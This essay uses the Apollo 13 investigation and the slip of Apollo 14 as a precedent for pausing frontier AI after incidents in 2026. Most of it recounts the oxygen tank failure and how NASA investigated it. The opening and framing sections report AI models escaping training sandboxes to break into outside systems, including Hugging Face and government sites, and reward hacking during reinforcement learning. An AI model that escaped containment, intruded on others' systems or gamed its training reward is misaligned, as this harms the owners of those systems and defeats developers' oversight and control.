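# The Apollo 13 investigation and the delay of Apollo 14 as a precedent for pausing frontier AI after an incident

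## The two kinds of pause being compared

Apollo 13 was meant to make the third crewed Moon landing, in April 1970. An oxygen tank failed on the way, the crew came home without landing, and NASA, the US space agency, flew no more Apollo missions until it had found the cause and changed the spacecraft. The next flight, Apollo 14, launched on 31 January 1971. In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI systems also made pauses, several of them after AI models had entered computer systems without permission. NASA stopped a dangerous programme after an accident and then restarted it, which is roughly what people now want AI companies to be able to do. Whether Apollo is a useful guide depends on what stopped in each case, and "pausing AI" can mean stopping different things.

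### Apollo 13 and the gap before Apollo 14

Apollo 13 left Florida on 11 April 1970 with James Lovell, John Swigert and Fred Haise aboard. They rode in the command module, the only part of the spacecraft that could return through the atmosphere. Behind it was the service module, which held the oxygen and the fuel cells that turned oxygen and hydrogen into electricity. A separate lunar module was to carry two of the men to the Moon's surface. The accident happened about 55 hours and 55 minutes into the flight, some 205,000 miles from Earth, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, a series of anniversary articles. Damaged wiring started a fire inside one of the two oxygen tanks, and the tank burst. The crew reported a loud bang and, a few minutes later, saw the spacecraft venting something into space. The other tank slowly lost pressure, and without oxygen the fuel cells could make no power.

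NASA called off the landing. The crew used the lunar module as a lifeboat. It was designed to support two men for two days, and now had to support three for about four. They swung round the Moon and splashed down in the Pacific on 17 April. Nobody died, so Apollo 13 was a near miss, meaning an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. On the day of the splashdown, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, and his deputy set up a review board to investigate.

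NASA then went about nine and a half months without a crewed flight, though people often say it was a year. Even the shorter figure depends on how you measure the delay.

| What the figure measures | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with no Apollo crew in space | Apollo 13 splashdown, 17 April 1970 | Apollo 14 launch, 31 January 1971 | 289 days |
| Launch to launch | 11 April 1970 | 31 January 1971 | 295 days |
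| Slip against the target NASA set in May 1970 | 3 December 1970 | 31 January 1971 | 59 days |
| Slip against the plan before the accident | October 1970 | 31 January 1971 | three to four months |

The top two rows give the gap between flights, and the bottom two give the slip against the schedule. NASA had already decided, for budget reasons, to fly only two Apollo missions a year. Even if the oxygen tank had held, the agency would have gone about six months without a launch, so well over half of the 289 days would have passed between flights anyway. Paine announced the January date on 30 June 1970, a change that another article in NASA's *50 Years Ago* series calls a "two-month delay".

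The gap measures how long NASA went without putting a crew at risk, while the slip is closer to the time lost to the accident. Training an AI model is a continuous activity, so a company that stops for two weeks loses about two weeks. The slip of two to four months is therefore the fair Apollo figure to compare with a pause in training, and using 289 days, let alone a year, makes NASA look more patient than it was.

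The grounding was also narrow, because it stopped only flights. Workers at the Kennedy Space Center were stacking the third stage of Apollo 14's rocket in mid-May, while the review board was still investigating, and the astronauts kept training all summer.

### How a frontier model gets from training to the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build frontier models and together carried out most of the pauses relevant here.

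Work on a model begins with pretraining. The company feeds the model a huge amount of text and other data, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of what comes next. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but is not yet very good at doing a job.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model tries tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this as learning by trial and error and points out that a model can earn the reward in ways its trainers never intended, such as cheating on the test. The field calls this reward hacking.

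Each RL task runs in an environment, a practice setting with a problem, some tools and a way of scoring. Many of the tools let the model write and run code, and some can reach the internet, so companies put a barrier called a sandbox around the environment to keep the model away from everything else. A model in RL is therefore already taking actions on computers long before it reaches customers. If the sandbox has a flaw, those actions can affect real systems outside it.

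Unlike a Moon flight, a training run can go back to an earlier point, because companies save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they go. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of RL after noticing signs of reward hacking and resumed from a checkpoint that predated them, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Testing happens during and after training. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. For these, Anthropic gives testers a version of the model with weaker protections against hacking, so they can find out what it can do when nothing holds it back. The tested version can therefore be more dangerous than the one the public eventually gets.

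Staff also use unreleased models to write software and to help with research, including research on the next model. Internal use here means running a model inside the company for any purpose, including testing, before or without release. It has become important enough for companies to make rules about it. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones.

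Release, finally, means making the model available to users outside the company. It often happens in steps, first to a few chosen partners and then to everyone else. A company that runs the model on computers it controls can reverse a release by cutting off access within hours, but once it has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

These stages overlap a good deal. A company may be training one version of a model while testing an earlier checkpoint and selling an older model, so "we paused" means little unless the company specifies which activity stopped.

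### Four things that "pausing AI" can mean

A company can stop training, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. It halted RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer-facing products continued in the meantime. Users of OpenAI's products would therefore have had little reason to notice.

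A pause can also stop internal use, meaning that the company stops running a model it has already built, either entirely or for certain jobs. OpenAI halted runs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Anthropic suspended tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, including tests by outside organisations. Although those organisations are not part of the company, their tests belong with internal use because the public still has no access to the model. Internal use also overlaps with training. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model and scoring what it does, so a ban on running models with tools stops a lot of training too.

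Holding back a release is different because the company already has a model it could offer to customers and chooses to wait or to give only some of them access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists slower releases and early access for selected partners among the measures both companies have taken. Such a delay protects the public from the model and the public's computers from its misuse. It does nothing about what the model might do inside the company, where staff can keep running it every day.

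The last possibility is withdrawal, which means taking a released model out of use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling both for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, so this withdrawal was also a pause.

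Most of the pauses of 2026 affected training or internal use. Besides the cases above, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused development for a second time within three months, and in November Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. These pauses fit poorly with the simplest version of the Apollo analogy, in which a release stands for a launch and AI companies should hold back releases after an incident as NASA held back Apollo 14. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the model was unreleased, so a rule about releases would not have covered it.

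NASA stopped flying because a bad oxygen tank could kill a crew during a flight. An AI release resembles a launch in that it has a date and the public watches it, but whether it is the comparable moment of danger depends on the risk. If a model might break out of its sandbox, the danger can come in training or testing, and the nearest equivalent to a launch is any run in which a capable model has powerful tools and a possible way out. The comparison between launch and release works better for misuse by strangers, which becomes a danger when the model is released. The June order concerned misuse, as Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's protections.

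The companies are wary of the word "pause" and mostly prefer "pacing". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable in the same essay that announced the six-week delay. The two positions are consistent because Amodei was rejecting a halt to the whole field, whereas a pause in the sense used here is a temporary stop to one defined activity by someone who intends to resume it. After Apollo 13, one agency put off one kind of flight, so the case is not an example of a whole field stopping.

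### Three questions and a test

Anyone who uses Apollo 13 as a precedent has to say what should trigger an AI pause. NASA had an obvious trigger, because a spacecraft had been crippled on its way to the Moon with three people inside. AI companies have paused after break-ins that physically hurt nobody, and Amodei said no specific incident prompted the November delay.

The two kinds of pause also differ in who decides. NASA ran every Apollo flight, and its administrator both appointed the investigators and announced the new launch dates. With AI, each company has mostly decided for itself, except in the case of the June order. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers being "willing (or required)" to restrain it at signs of trouble. The words "or required" matter because they include restraint that a developer has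 not chosen.

The remaining question is how long a pause should last, including both the number of weeks and what the company must show before the activity resumes.

On all three, the test is whether the feature that made the Apollo pause work is also present in the AI case. Other likenesses between 1970 and 2026, such as expensive machines and worried politicians, are easy to find but prove nothing. The Apollo pause worked at least in the sense that NASA explained the failure, altered the spacecraft and landed Apollo 14 on the Moon on 5 February 1971, though one successful flight cannot show that every day of the delay was necessary.

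Suppose the Apollo 14 delay worked because investigators could trace the Apollo 13 accident to a particular tank, which engineers then redesigned. The precedent would apply well to a flaw in a sandbox, since engineers can find it, fix it and check that it stays fixed. It would apply less well to the model's tendency to cause harm in order to finish a task. Anthropic attributes that tendency partly to flawed RL environments and says future incidents may have different causes. A pause after a single incident could therefore let engineers fix the sandbox without correcting the model's behavior.

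## How the oxygen tank failed, and the warning before launch

The tank that failed was one of two oxygen tanks on a shelf in Apollo 13's service module. It had malfunctioned on the launch pad less than three weeks before the flight. The managers responsible investigated, believed they had found the cause, and launched. Some of what they missed was specific to this tank, and some was present in every tank of the same type. This difference determines whether NASA needed to ground the later spacecraft or only to get rid of a bad part.

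### The tank and its switches

Each oxygen tank was a metal sphere inside another, with a vacuum between them to keep heat out. It held 320 pounds of oxygen at roughly 900 pounds per square inch (psi), about sixty times atmospheric pressure, according to NASA's *Report of Apollo 13 Review Board* (1970). Oxygen in that state is supercritical, which means it fills the tank as one dense fluid instead of separating into liquid and gas.

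The oxygen tank contained two long assemblies, a heater tube and a quantity probe. The heater tube carried two electric heaters, which kept the pressure up as the crew used the oxygen, and two small fans, which stirred it. The quantity probe measured how much oxygen was left, and workers filled and drained the tank through the probe's hollow core. The fill tube assembly, a few short pieces of tubing made from metal and the plastic Teflon, connected that core to the line outside. The specifications allowed such loose dimensions that, in the worst case, the pieces might not reach across the gap. Teflon also insulated the electric wires. Workers threaded these wires through the tank without a proper view of them, and nobody could inspect them after the tank was welded shut.

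Each heater had a thermostatic switch to cut the current if the temperature reached about 80 °F (27 °C). The tank normally stayed between −300 and −100 °F, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design, so nobody expected to need the switches.

Beech Aircraft made the tanks for North American Rockwell, the main contractor for the command and service modules. NASA's *Apollo Spacecraft Program Management Systems*, part of an appendix to the board's report, traces the switches back to a specification of November 1962, which mentioned only the spacecraft's 28-volt supply. North American then built ground equipment that ran at 65 volts, because the higher voltage brought the tanks up to pressure faster. In February 1965 it told Beech that the heaters would also have to work at 65 volts. Beech sent its switch supplier a new specification in July but left the 28-volt rating unchanged, and nobody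 at Beech, North American or NASA noticed.

The mismatch did no harm while the switches stayed closed, because nearly all the voltage was across the heater and almost none across the contacts. When the contacts open, the current concentrates in the last points still touching, melts them, and continues through the hot vapour in the gap as an arc. The arc needs a minimum voltage to keep burning, and that minimum rises as the gap widens. At 28 volts the arc goes out almost at once, but at 65 volts it can keep burning and melt the faces of the contacts, which weld together if they touch again before they cool. The launch site supplied direct current, which doesn't have the repeated drops to zero that help put out an arc in household alternating current.

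After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure in tests reported in a separate volume of NASA's *Report of Apollo 13 Review Board*. A similar switch worked normally at 31 volts with currents of up to 3.5 amperes, but at 65 volts it fused shut as it began to open, with a current of only 1.5 amperes. The launch team at Kennedy Space Center had used 6.5 amperes.

Beech had tested the switches in an oven and confirmed that they opened, but never with the heater current running through them. Launch crews ran the heaters only in fairly full tanks, which kept the switches cold. In flight, a switch would have opened only if its tank had run almost dry. Apollo 7 to 12 had each carried two tanks of essentially the same design without trouble, but their switches had never had to interrupt the 65-volt supply, so those flights were no evidence that the switches could do so.

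### A dropped shelf and a tank that would not empty

Tank 2 was originally meant for Apollo 10. On 21 October 1968, workers at North American's plant in Downey, California, began to lift out its shelf to modify some vacuum pumps, but they had left one bolt in place. The front of the shelf rose about two inches (5 cm), the lifting fixture broke, and the shelf fell back. Engineers calculated that such a drop should have done no damage. NASA later thought it likely that the shelf had first jerked upwards, perhaps knocking the top of the tank against the shelf above. The tank passed new tests, but these did not include filling it with liquid oxygen and could not have revealed a leak at the fill tube. In November, workers installed the shelf in the service module that would fly on Apollo 13.

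The board thought it rather unlikely that the drop had damaged the tank, but said the jolt could have shifted a fill tube that was already loose. Whatever the cause, something inside the tank had changed since early 1967, when Beech had emptied it without difficulty.

Engineers next tried to empty tank 2 on 23 March 1970, during a countdown rehearsal at Kennedy. They normally emptied a tank by blowing oxygen gas in through one pipe to push the liquid out through the fill line. Tank 1 drained normally, but tank 2, which should have gone down to about half full, stopped at 92 percent. The engineers first blamed a filter in the ground equipment. When they found nothing wrong with the filter, they suspected the fill tube. If its joints leaked, the incoming gas could flow straight into the outgoing line without pushing the liquid out.

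On 27 March they decided to boil the oxygen off. They switched on the heaters at 65 volts and, an hour and a half later, the fans. After six hours the tank was still 35 percent full, so they began raising the pressure to about 300 psi, holding it there for a few minutes and then releasing it. The tank was empty after five of these cycles. By then the heaters had been on for about eight hours.

Early in those eight hours, the tank warmed enough that the switches should have opened. The board concluded that they welded shut as they started to open. The temperature gauge went off the top of its scale at about the same point, roughly 80 °F. Its sensor was on the quantity probe rather than the heater tube, so it did not show how hot the tube was getting. The board estimated that parts of the tube reached about 1,000 °F (538 °C).

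Other instruments could have revealed the failure. Ammeters on the control panel would have shown a drop in current if the switches had opened, and a recorder tracing the heater voltage showed no sign of the switches working. Nobody noticed either, according to the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations*. The launch team had broken no rule. Its instructions limited the heaters' voltage and current but not how long they could run, and the team assumed that the switches would protect the tank.

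Engineers later baked samples of wire in flowing oxygen to find out what such heat does to Teflon insulation. NASA reported that an hour at 752 °F made almost no difference. Half an hour at 860 °F removed about a third of the insulation's weight, and half an hour at 932 °F removed all of it. Eight hours with parts of the heater tube near 1,000 °F could easily have left bare wire beside the fan motors.

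### The decision to launch

Engineers gave the emptying problem plenty of attention. Over the weekend of 27 March, the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston drew up a seven-item checklist, and engineers at Houston, Kennedy, North American and Beech worked through it, mostly by telephone. NASA's *Report of Project Management Panel* identifies the four people who jointly judged the tank fit to fly: the Apollo managers at Beech and North American, the director of launch operations at Kennedy, and the manager of the Apollo spacecraft office in Houston.

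Most of the checklist concerned the loose fill tube. An X-ray could not show the tube clearly enough. The tank filled normally on 30 March, but the team needed the heaters again to empty it. If a loose piece of metal short-circuited the quantity gauge, Beech's tests put the spark's energy at seven thousandths of a joule, too little to cause anything worse than the loss of the gauge.

Replacing the shelf would have taken at least 45 hours. Workers would have had to do by hand a job for which the factory had special equipment, and they might have damaged whatever was nearby. NASA had enough time, since launch was still twelve days away at the filling test and it had scheduled the test to allow for a replacement. The managers kept the tank because they thought the loose tube was the whole problem, in which case replacing the shelf would have added more risk than it removed.

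The two NASA managers had never heard of the dropped shelf and did not know that the heaters had run for eight hours, though people at North American's plant knew about both. Somebody had apparently mentioned the eight hours during a long telephone call, but it played no part in the decision. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, those who knew about the heating did not think of the damage it might do, and so never alerted Apollo's management.

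The managers had also been misinformed. Although the last part of Beech's procedure for emptying tanks was much the same, they believed that Beech used a different method, which made the tank's normal emptying in 1967 seem irrelevant. They also believed that a tank from a test spacecraft had shown similar trouble. Technicians took that tank apart, found a loose fill tube and treated it as confirmation of the theory. But the test tank had probably emptied normally, and if so, a loose tube did not explain the trouble.

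Nobody asked how eight hours of heating might have affected the inside of tank 2, although a checklist item calling for details of the abnormal emptying could have prompted the question. Nobody consulted the tank's history either, although the drop was on record. NASA explained that Apollo's managers seldom searched the records of hardware that had passed its tests, because a part was either fit to fly or unfit, with "no gray area" in between.

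The board was confident that the managers would have replaced the tank if they had known about the long heating with failed switches. The managers said only that the missing information could have changed their decision. They would surely have replaced the tank if they had known that the switches had failed. If they had learned only that the heaters had been on for eight hours, they might still have kept it, because everyone would have assumed that the switches had kept the heaters cool.

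### The fire in flight

The crew turned on the fans in tank 2 three times without starting a fire. The first time, nearly 47 hours into the flight, the quantity gauge failed. The board attributed the failure to a short circuit and thought a loose piece of the fill tube could have caused it. So the one hazard the managers had studied may have occurred, and it was as harmless as Beech had predicted.

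The crew started the fans for the fourth time at 55 hours, 53 minutes and 20 seconds into the flight. Less than three seconds later, the current from one fuel cell briefly jumped by 11 amperes and one of the fans lost power. Thirteen seconds after that, the pressure in the tank began to climb. Further short circuits stopped the other fan. About a minute and a half after the fans had started, the crew heard the bang. An alarm should have warned them of the rising pressure, but an earlier alarm about a hydrogen tank was still active and blocked it. The Apollo 13 Review Board thought that nobody could have saved the tank by then.

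Teflon does not keep burning in ordinary air, because its carbon-fluorine bonds are very strong and because air is mostly nitrogen, which absorbs heat without feeding the flame. In the tank, however, the insulation was surrounded by pure oxygen many times denser than air. Under those conditions, a hot enough spark can start a reaction that sustains itself. The reaction turns Teflon and oxygen into gases such as carbon dioxide and carbonyl fluoride and releases about 2,000 British thermal units (Btu) of heat per pound.

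NASA checked these figures against the flight data. Eight joules or less would ignite the insulation, and engineers estimated that the first short circuit had released at least ten. Burning the roughly 0.13 pounds of insulation on the wires would release about 260 Btu, at least twice the heat needed to produce the pressure rise. The electricity flowing into the tank could not have produced that rise without a fire. In weightlessness, flame spread along the wires as slowly as an eighth of an inch per second, which was consistent with the gradual rise in pressure.

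The board thought the fire probably followed the wires to the narrow metal tube where they left the tank, and weakened the metal there until it gave way. Oxygen then rushed out, blew a panel off the side of the service module and damaged the other tank or its plumbing. Anderson writes in *A Case Study of the Failure on Apollo 13* that an explosion over-pressured the tank, but the highest recorded pressure was 1,008 psi, and the tank's burst pressure was about 2,200 psi.

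### What the board could prove

This account is a reconstruction, because the crew cast off the service module before re-entry and it burned up in the atmosphere, so nobody could examine the tank afterward. The investigators relied on measurements the spacecraft had radioed home, the crew's photographs, the paperwork, and nearly a hundred tests and analyses using similar parts. At the hearing printed as the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 13 Mission Review* (1970), Edgar Cortright, the board's chairman, showed the senators a cut-open tank from one of the test fires.

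A test can show that a step in the failure was possible, or even that it had to follow from the step before, but not that it happened in this tank.

| Step | Evidence for it | Where the weakness lay |
|---|---|---|
| Switches unable to open safely at 65 volts | Proved, by documents and by test | Every tank of this type |
| Fill tube out of place | Inferred from the trouble in emptying the tank | This tank, though the loose dimensions applied to all |
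| Switches welded shut | Inferred from the heater records; a test reproduced it | This tank |
| Heater tube near 1,000 °F and insulation ruined | Inferred; tests reproduced it | This tank |
| Short circuits in the fan wiring | Instruments recorded the surges in flight; the exact spot is unknown | This tank |
| Teflon fire | Inferred from pressure and temperature; tests reproduced it | Flammable material in every tank |
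| Metal failure at the top of the tank | Inferred; tests showed that it was possible | Wires left every tank by the same route |

The fill tube is the least certain part of the explanation. The board called its displacement probable and could not say for certain that the dropped shelf was to blame. The repair did not depend on the answer, because even if something else had stopped the tank from emptying, the switches would still have had the wrong rating and the tank would still have held flammable material next to electric wires. The board accepted that the exact starting point of the fire "may never be known with certainty" and said that NASA understood enough to prevent another one. Investigators can thus support a repair before they have answered every question, provided that the open questions do not affect what engineers need to change.

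### An "unusual combination of mistakes"

The Apollo 13 Review Board blamed the accident on an "unusual combination of mistakes" together with a "somewhat deficient and unforgiving design", not on a chance malfunction "in a statistical sense". A light bulb burning out is a chance malfunction in this sense. Some bulbs fail even when their makers and users have done everything right, and the sensible response is to carry a spare. Serious damage to tank 2, by contrast, was almost certain given those switches and those eight hours of heating, and anyone who had known about both could have predicted it.

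The failure still depended partly on chance. If the fill tube had fitted more tightly, nobody would have needed the heaters to empty the tank, and Apollo 13 might well have reached the Moon and come home with the wrong switches aboard. Later missions might have done the same. Although the combination of faults was unusual, some of them were common, including the switch error, which was nearly five years old and present in one tank after another.

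The tank's "unforgiving" design deserves as much attention as the mistakes. It put fuel, oxygen and possible sources of sparks in one closed space, so a single electrical fault could start a fire. NASA had recorded a number of short circuits among the fan motors during production, and one motor had apparently shorted in flight on Apollo 6, an uncrewed mission. Engineers responded by giving each motor its own fuses, but tests after Apollo 13 showed that those fuses would let through enough energy to ignite Teflon before they blew, so the fire hazard had remained. NASA had also re-examined the service module's oxygen system after a fire in a cabin full of pure oxygen killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, but missed the danger in the tank.

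### Shared faults and one-off defects

Apollo 13's oxygen tank had both one-off defects and shared design faults, which are faults in the drawings or specification that affect everything built from them. The displaced fill tube and the ruined insulation were one-off defects, the kind caused by dropping or overheating a single tank, and scrapping the tank would have dealt with them. The switches and the flammable interior were shared design faults, and Beech's contract covered 47 tanks of this type.

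Whether a fault is shared or limited to one unit matters a great deal when deciding on a pause. If only tank 2 had been defective, NASA could have inspected the tanks for Apollo 14, replaced any doubtful one and kept to its schedule. Inspection is little help with a shared fault, because a tank can match its specification and still be dangerous. That is a reason to stop every spacecraft of the type until engineers have changed the design. Similarly, a harmful tendency that an AI model picked up in training is a shared fault, because every copy of the model has it, while a badly configured sandbox may be a one-off.

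The board asked for a redesign and not just a new rule, because the tank could catch fire in several ways. Workers could scrape the wire insulation against sharp metal edges during assembly, and the fan motors could short-circuit on their own. The accident had required hours of heating at 65 volts in a nearly empty tank. NASA could have banned that much more quickly with a one-line instruction to launch crews, but the ban would have prevented only an exact repeat.

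The board also found a similar combination of high-pressure oxygen, Teflon and wiring in a valve module that supplied oxygen to the fuel cells, and the wiring there had no fuse. Because other systems could have the same fault, the board recommended that NASA re-examine all its spacecraft, rockets and ground equipment that held dense oxygen or other strong oxidisers.

On the day of the splashdown, NASA knew that the spacecraft had lost its oxygen, but not whether the cause was one bad tank or all of them. It had to investigate to find out, and until then it had good reason to keep every Apollo crew on the ground, even though the cause might have turned out to be a single part that workers could replace in about two days.

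## How NASA investigated and who decided to fly again

Thomas Paine and his deputy, George Low, set up a review board on 17 April 1970. Without it, the people who ran Apollo would have investigated the accident on their own. A 1966 rule, reprinted in the board's report, required the head of each programme office to find the cause of any failure in his area, correct it and inform the deputy administrator. The deputy administrator could also order a separate investigation by a board of "appropriate NASA officials", which would be independent of the programme that had failed but still part of the agency.

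### The board, its panels and the team in Houston

Paine and Low asked the board to establish the probable cause of the accident, judge how well the crew and ground teams had recovered from it, and recommend corrective action. Edgar Cortright, the board's chairman, could set his own procedures, bring in experts and order further investigations, and every part of NASA had to help him. He reported directly to Paine and Low, so his findings did not have to pass through Apollo's managers. But the board could not ground a spacecraft, clear one for launch, or make anyone adopt its recommendations.

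Cortright directed NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia and had spent most of his career on aerodynamics and uncrewed spacecraft. On 21 April Paine and Low named seven other members. Hans Mark directed NASA's Ames centre and John Clark directed its Goddard centre. Vincent Johnson was an engineering manager in the office for uncrewed science missions, and Robert Allnutt was a lawyer and Paine's assistant. Neil Armstrong had commanded the first Moon landing nine months earlier. Milton Klein managed a nuclear rocket office that NASA shared with the Atomic Energy Commission. Only Brigadier General Walter Hedrick, the Air Force's director of space, came entirely from outside NASA.

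According to NASA's *Board Releases and Press Statements* (1970), the agency excluded anyone with direct responsibility for Apollo 13 from the board. Some members still had close ties to Apollo. In 1967 and 1968, Cortright had been a deputy head of the Office of Manned Space Flight, which ran Apollo. Armstrong still worked at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, which managed the spacecraft.

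Four panels did the detailed work, each under a senior official from outside the Apollo programme:

- The mission events panel reconstructed the flight from radioed measurements, transcripts, and interviews with the crew and flight controllers.
- The manufacturing and test panel went through the history of the hardware, from the factory to the countdown.
- The design panel examined how the tank could have failed and looked for similar hazards in other systems.
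- The project management panel studied how NASA and its contractors had organised the work and passed information to each other.

The exclusion did not apply to the panels. NASA's *Board History and Procedures* shows that the mission events panel included a Houston flight director and Kennedy's director of spacecraft operations. The design panel included a headquarters project officer for the command and service modules. They knew the systems well but were also examining the work of close colleagues. The project management panel, which had to judge those colleagues most directly, had no members from the Apollo programme.

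James McDivitt led a second investigation alongside the board's. He managed the Apollo spacecraft office in Houston and was one of the four people who had judged the tank fit to fly. His team supplied most of the basic data. Cortright told reporters on 21 April that the engineers in Houston and at the contractors knew the hardware best, so the board would "audit their work" while staying independent enough to check it. Board members met McDivitt's people at eight most mornings and went to the team's technical meeting at six in the evening. They also made their own requests for data, analyses and tests, including a formal list of 62 on 4 May.

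### Eight weeks of testing

Several hundred people worked on the board's tests and analyses over about six weeks. They did most of the work in Houston and at five other NASA centres, and some at contractors' plants, including those of North American and Beech. According to NASA, Cortright or his chosen monitor approved each request for this work, which then went through Houston's Apollo office. Board representatives watched many of the tests.

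Besides overloading switches and baking wire, the testers recreated conditions that are hard to produce on Earth. At the Lewis Research Center in Ohio, engineers dropped burning wire down a 500-foot shaft to measure how fast Teflon burned during a few seconds of weightlessness. Langley engineers used a half-scale model of the service module to measure how much pressure from escaping gas it took to blow off the side panel. In Houston, the board watched a fire in a full-size tank. Analysts also drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that could have caused it.

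Cortright had hoped to finish in three or four weeks. On 1 May Low told reporters he expected the report around 1 June, but that the board would get more time if it needed it. By 21 May Cortright was circulating a third draft of the findings. On 25 May the board postponed its report to wait for the Langley panel tests. Two days later its members heard that heater switches had failed during a test in Houston.

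Those switches were central to the explanation. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *The Apollo 13 Accident* (1970), the record of a hearing on 16 June, includes Cortright's account of the board's thinking before it knew about them. Its members had concentrated on how workers might have damaged the wiring while assembling the tank, and had convinced themselves that such damage could cause a fire even if the switches were good. If the board had kept to Cortright's first estimate, it would have reported by about 19 May, four weeks earlier than it did. It would probably still have asked for a redesign, but it would have missed the mistake that ruined this tank.

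All eight board members agreed with every finding and recommendation in the report. Cortright delivered it on 15 June, and NASA published it the same afternoon. Paine told the House committee the next morning that he had not yet had time to study it in detail. NASA's leaders therefore had little chance to soften the report before the public saw it.

Some of the testing was unfinished. When Representative Charles Mosher of Ohio asked whether any mystery remained, Cortright said he knew of none, but described a test that had not gone as the board expected. Beech had repeated the whole emptying procedure on a full-size tank. One switch stayed closed, as the board's explanation required, but the terminals of the other melted and fell out, cutting the power to its heater. The tank stayed cooler than the board thought Apollo 13's had been, and the insulation survived. Beech was running the test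 again.

This result showed that two switches of the same kind could fail differently under the same treatment. It did not refute the explanation, since other tests had reproduced both the welded switches and the ruined insulation. Cortright had recessed the board "subject to call" instead of dissolving it, and planned to bring it back later in the year to see whether the remaining results changed its findings. In the chapter reprinted by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, the board wrote that some details might change but that a fundamentally different conclusion was most unlikely. Paine formally asked Cortright on 30 June to reconvene the board. NASA could therefore start the repair while keeping the investigation open.

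### Who decided what

Dale Myers headed the Office of Manned Space Flight, and Rocco Petrone directed the Apollo programme under him. On 20 April Paine and Low told Myers that the board's appointment did not relieve him of his "continuing full responsibility" for Apollo, and told him to prepare his own recommendations for changes before Apollo 14. The work after the accident therefore divided roughly into four roles.

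| Role | Who held it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | The review board | Reported on 15 June, using much of the data from McDivitt's team |
| Recommending changes | The review board | Made nine recommendations, which Myers's office then reviewed |
| Choosing and carrying out the changes | The Apollo programme, under Myers and Petrone | Petrone proposed a set of changes on 27 June, and Myers endorsed it |
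| Setting the launch date | Paine, together with Low | Approved the changes and, on 30 June, postponed the launch to 31 January 1971 at the earliest |

The board recommended keeping wiring and unsealed motors out of contact with the oxygen, or finding some other way to prevent an electrical fire, but it did not design the new tank. McDivitt's engineers had begun comparing designs long before the board reported. Low discussed the options with Myers, Petrone and McDivitt on 1 May, but they made no decision. NASA saved time by letting engineers study possible repairs while investigators worked on the cause.

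The board had no say over the schedule either. When Mosher asked on 16 June whether December was still a good time for Apollo 14, Cortright thought the new hardware would make the date hard to meet. He said "I am not qualified to say" whether NASA could manage it. When Paine postponed the launch two weeks later, he explained in a letter to Representative Joseph Karth of Minnesota that Myers's office needed the time to design, build and test the modifications.

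Because these roles were divided, Cortright could look for the cause without having to protect a launch date, and could ask for an expensive redesign without explaining how it would affect Apollo's schedule. Myers and Petrone had to weigh the schedule, but by then the board's recommendations were public, and ignoring one would have been awkward. Paine was responsible for both the investigation and the return to flight, having appointed the investigators, approved the repair and chosen the date.

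None of the directives that Paine and Low issued on 17, 20 and 21 April ordered a stop to Apollo flights. Such an order was hardly necessary, because Apollo 14 was not due until October and could not launch until NASA's managers approved it. On the day of the splashdown, NASA announced that decisions about Apollo 14 would depend on the findings of the board, the manned flight office and a separate safety panel. Paine gave the clearest condition for resuming flights on 30 June, when he told Karth that NASA would implement the board's recommendations before it approved the launch.

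Apollo stayed grounded because nobody gave permission to fly. Withholding permission is easier than stopping something already under way, such as an AI training run, which continues unless the company orders it to stop.

### The safety panel and Congress

Paine also asked the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review the board's methods and findings. Congress had created the panel in 1967 to advise NASA's administrator on hazards. Its chairman, Charles Harrington, ran a company that managed nuclear reactors for the Atomic Energy Commission. He could attend the board's meetings as an observer, and panel members met the board several times during the investigation. Harrington sent Paine the panel's assessment on 25 June, ten days after the board reported.

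Paine then also asked the panel to examine how NASA's managers were carrying out the board's recommendations. He wanted its views by the final readiness review for Apollo 14. The panel could only advise him, but its advice would arrive while he could still postpone the launch.

NASA officials appeared before a Senate committee on 24 April, a week after the splashdown (U.S. Senate, *Apollo 13 Mission*, 1970). The same day, Paine described the suspect tank as a fairly simple component and predicted that correcting it would not be a major task. The House committee decided to wait until NASA had finished investigating, but placed James Wilson, a member of its technical staff, with the board as an observer.

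Members of the House committee praised the report on 16 June and then pressed NASA on its management. Ken Hechler of West Virginia complained that the recommendations were almost entirely technical. He said that after both the 1967 fire and Apollo 13, NASA had corrected the equipment but done little about its administration. He wanted a group of sceptics who would keep asking awkward questions about what contractors delivered, even if it made them unpopular.

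James Fulton of Pennsylvania proposed an independent inspector general who would report to NASA's top management. He argued that a worker who found a fault could complain only to a contractor or to managers who wanted to get on with the job. Fulton asked General Hedrick whether the Air Force had an inspector general and needed one for its space work, and Hedrick answered yes to both. Armstrong agreed that it helped to give such people some independent authority.

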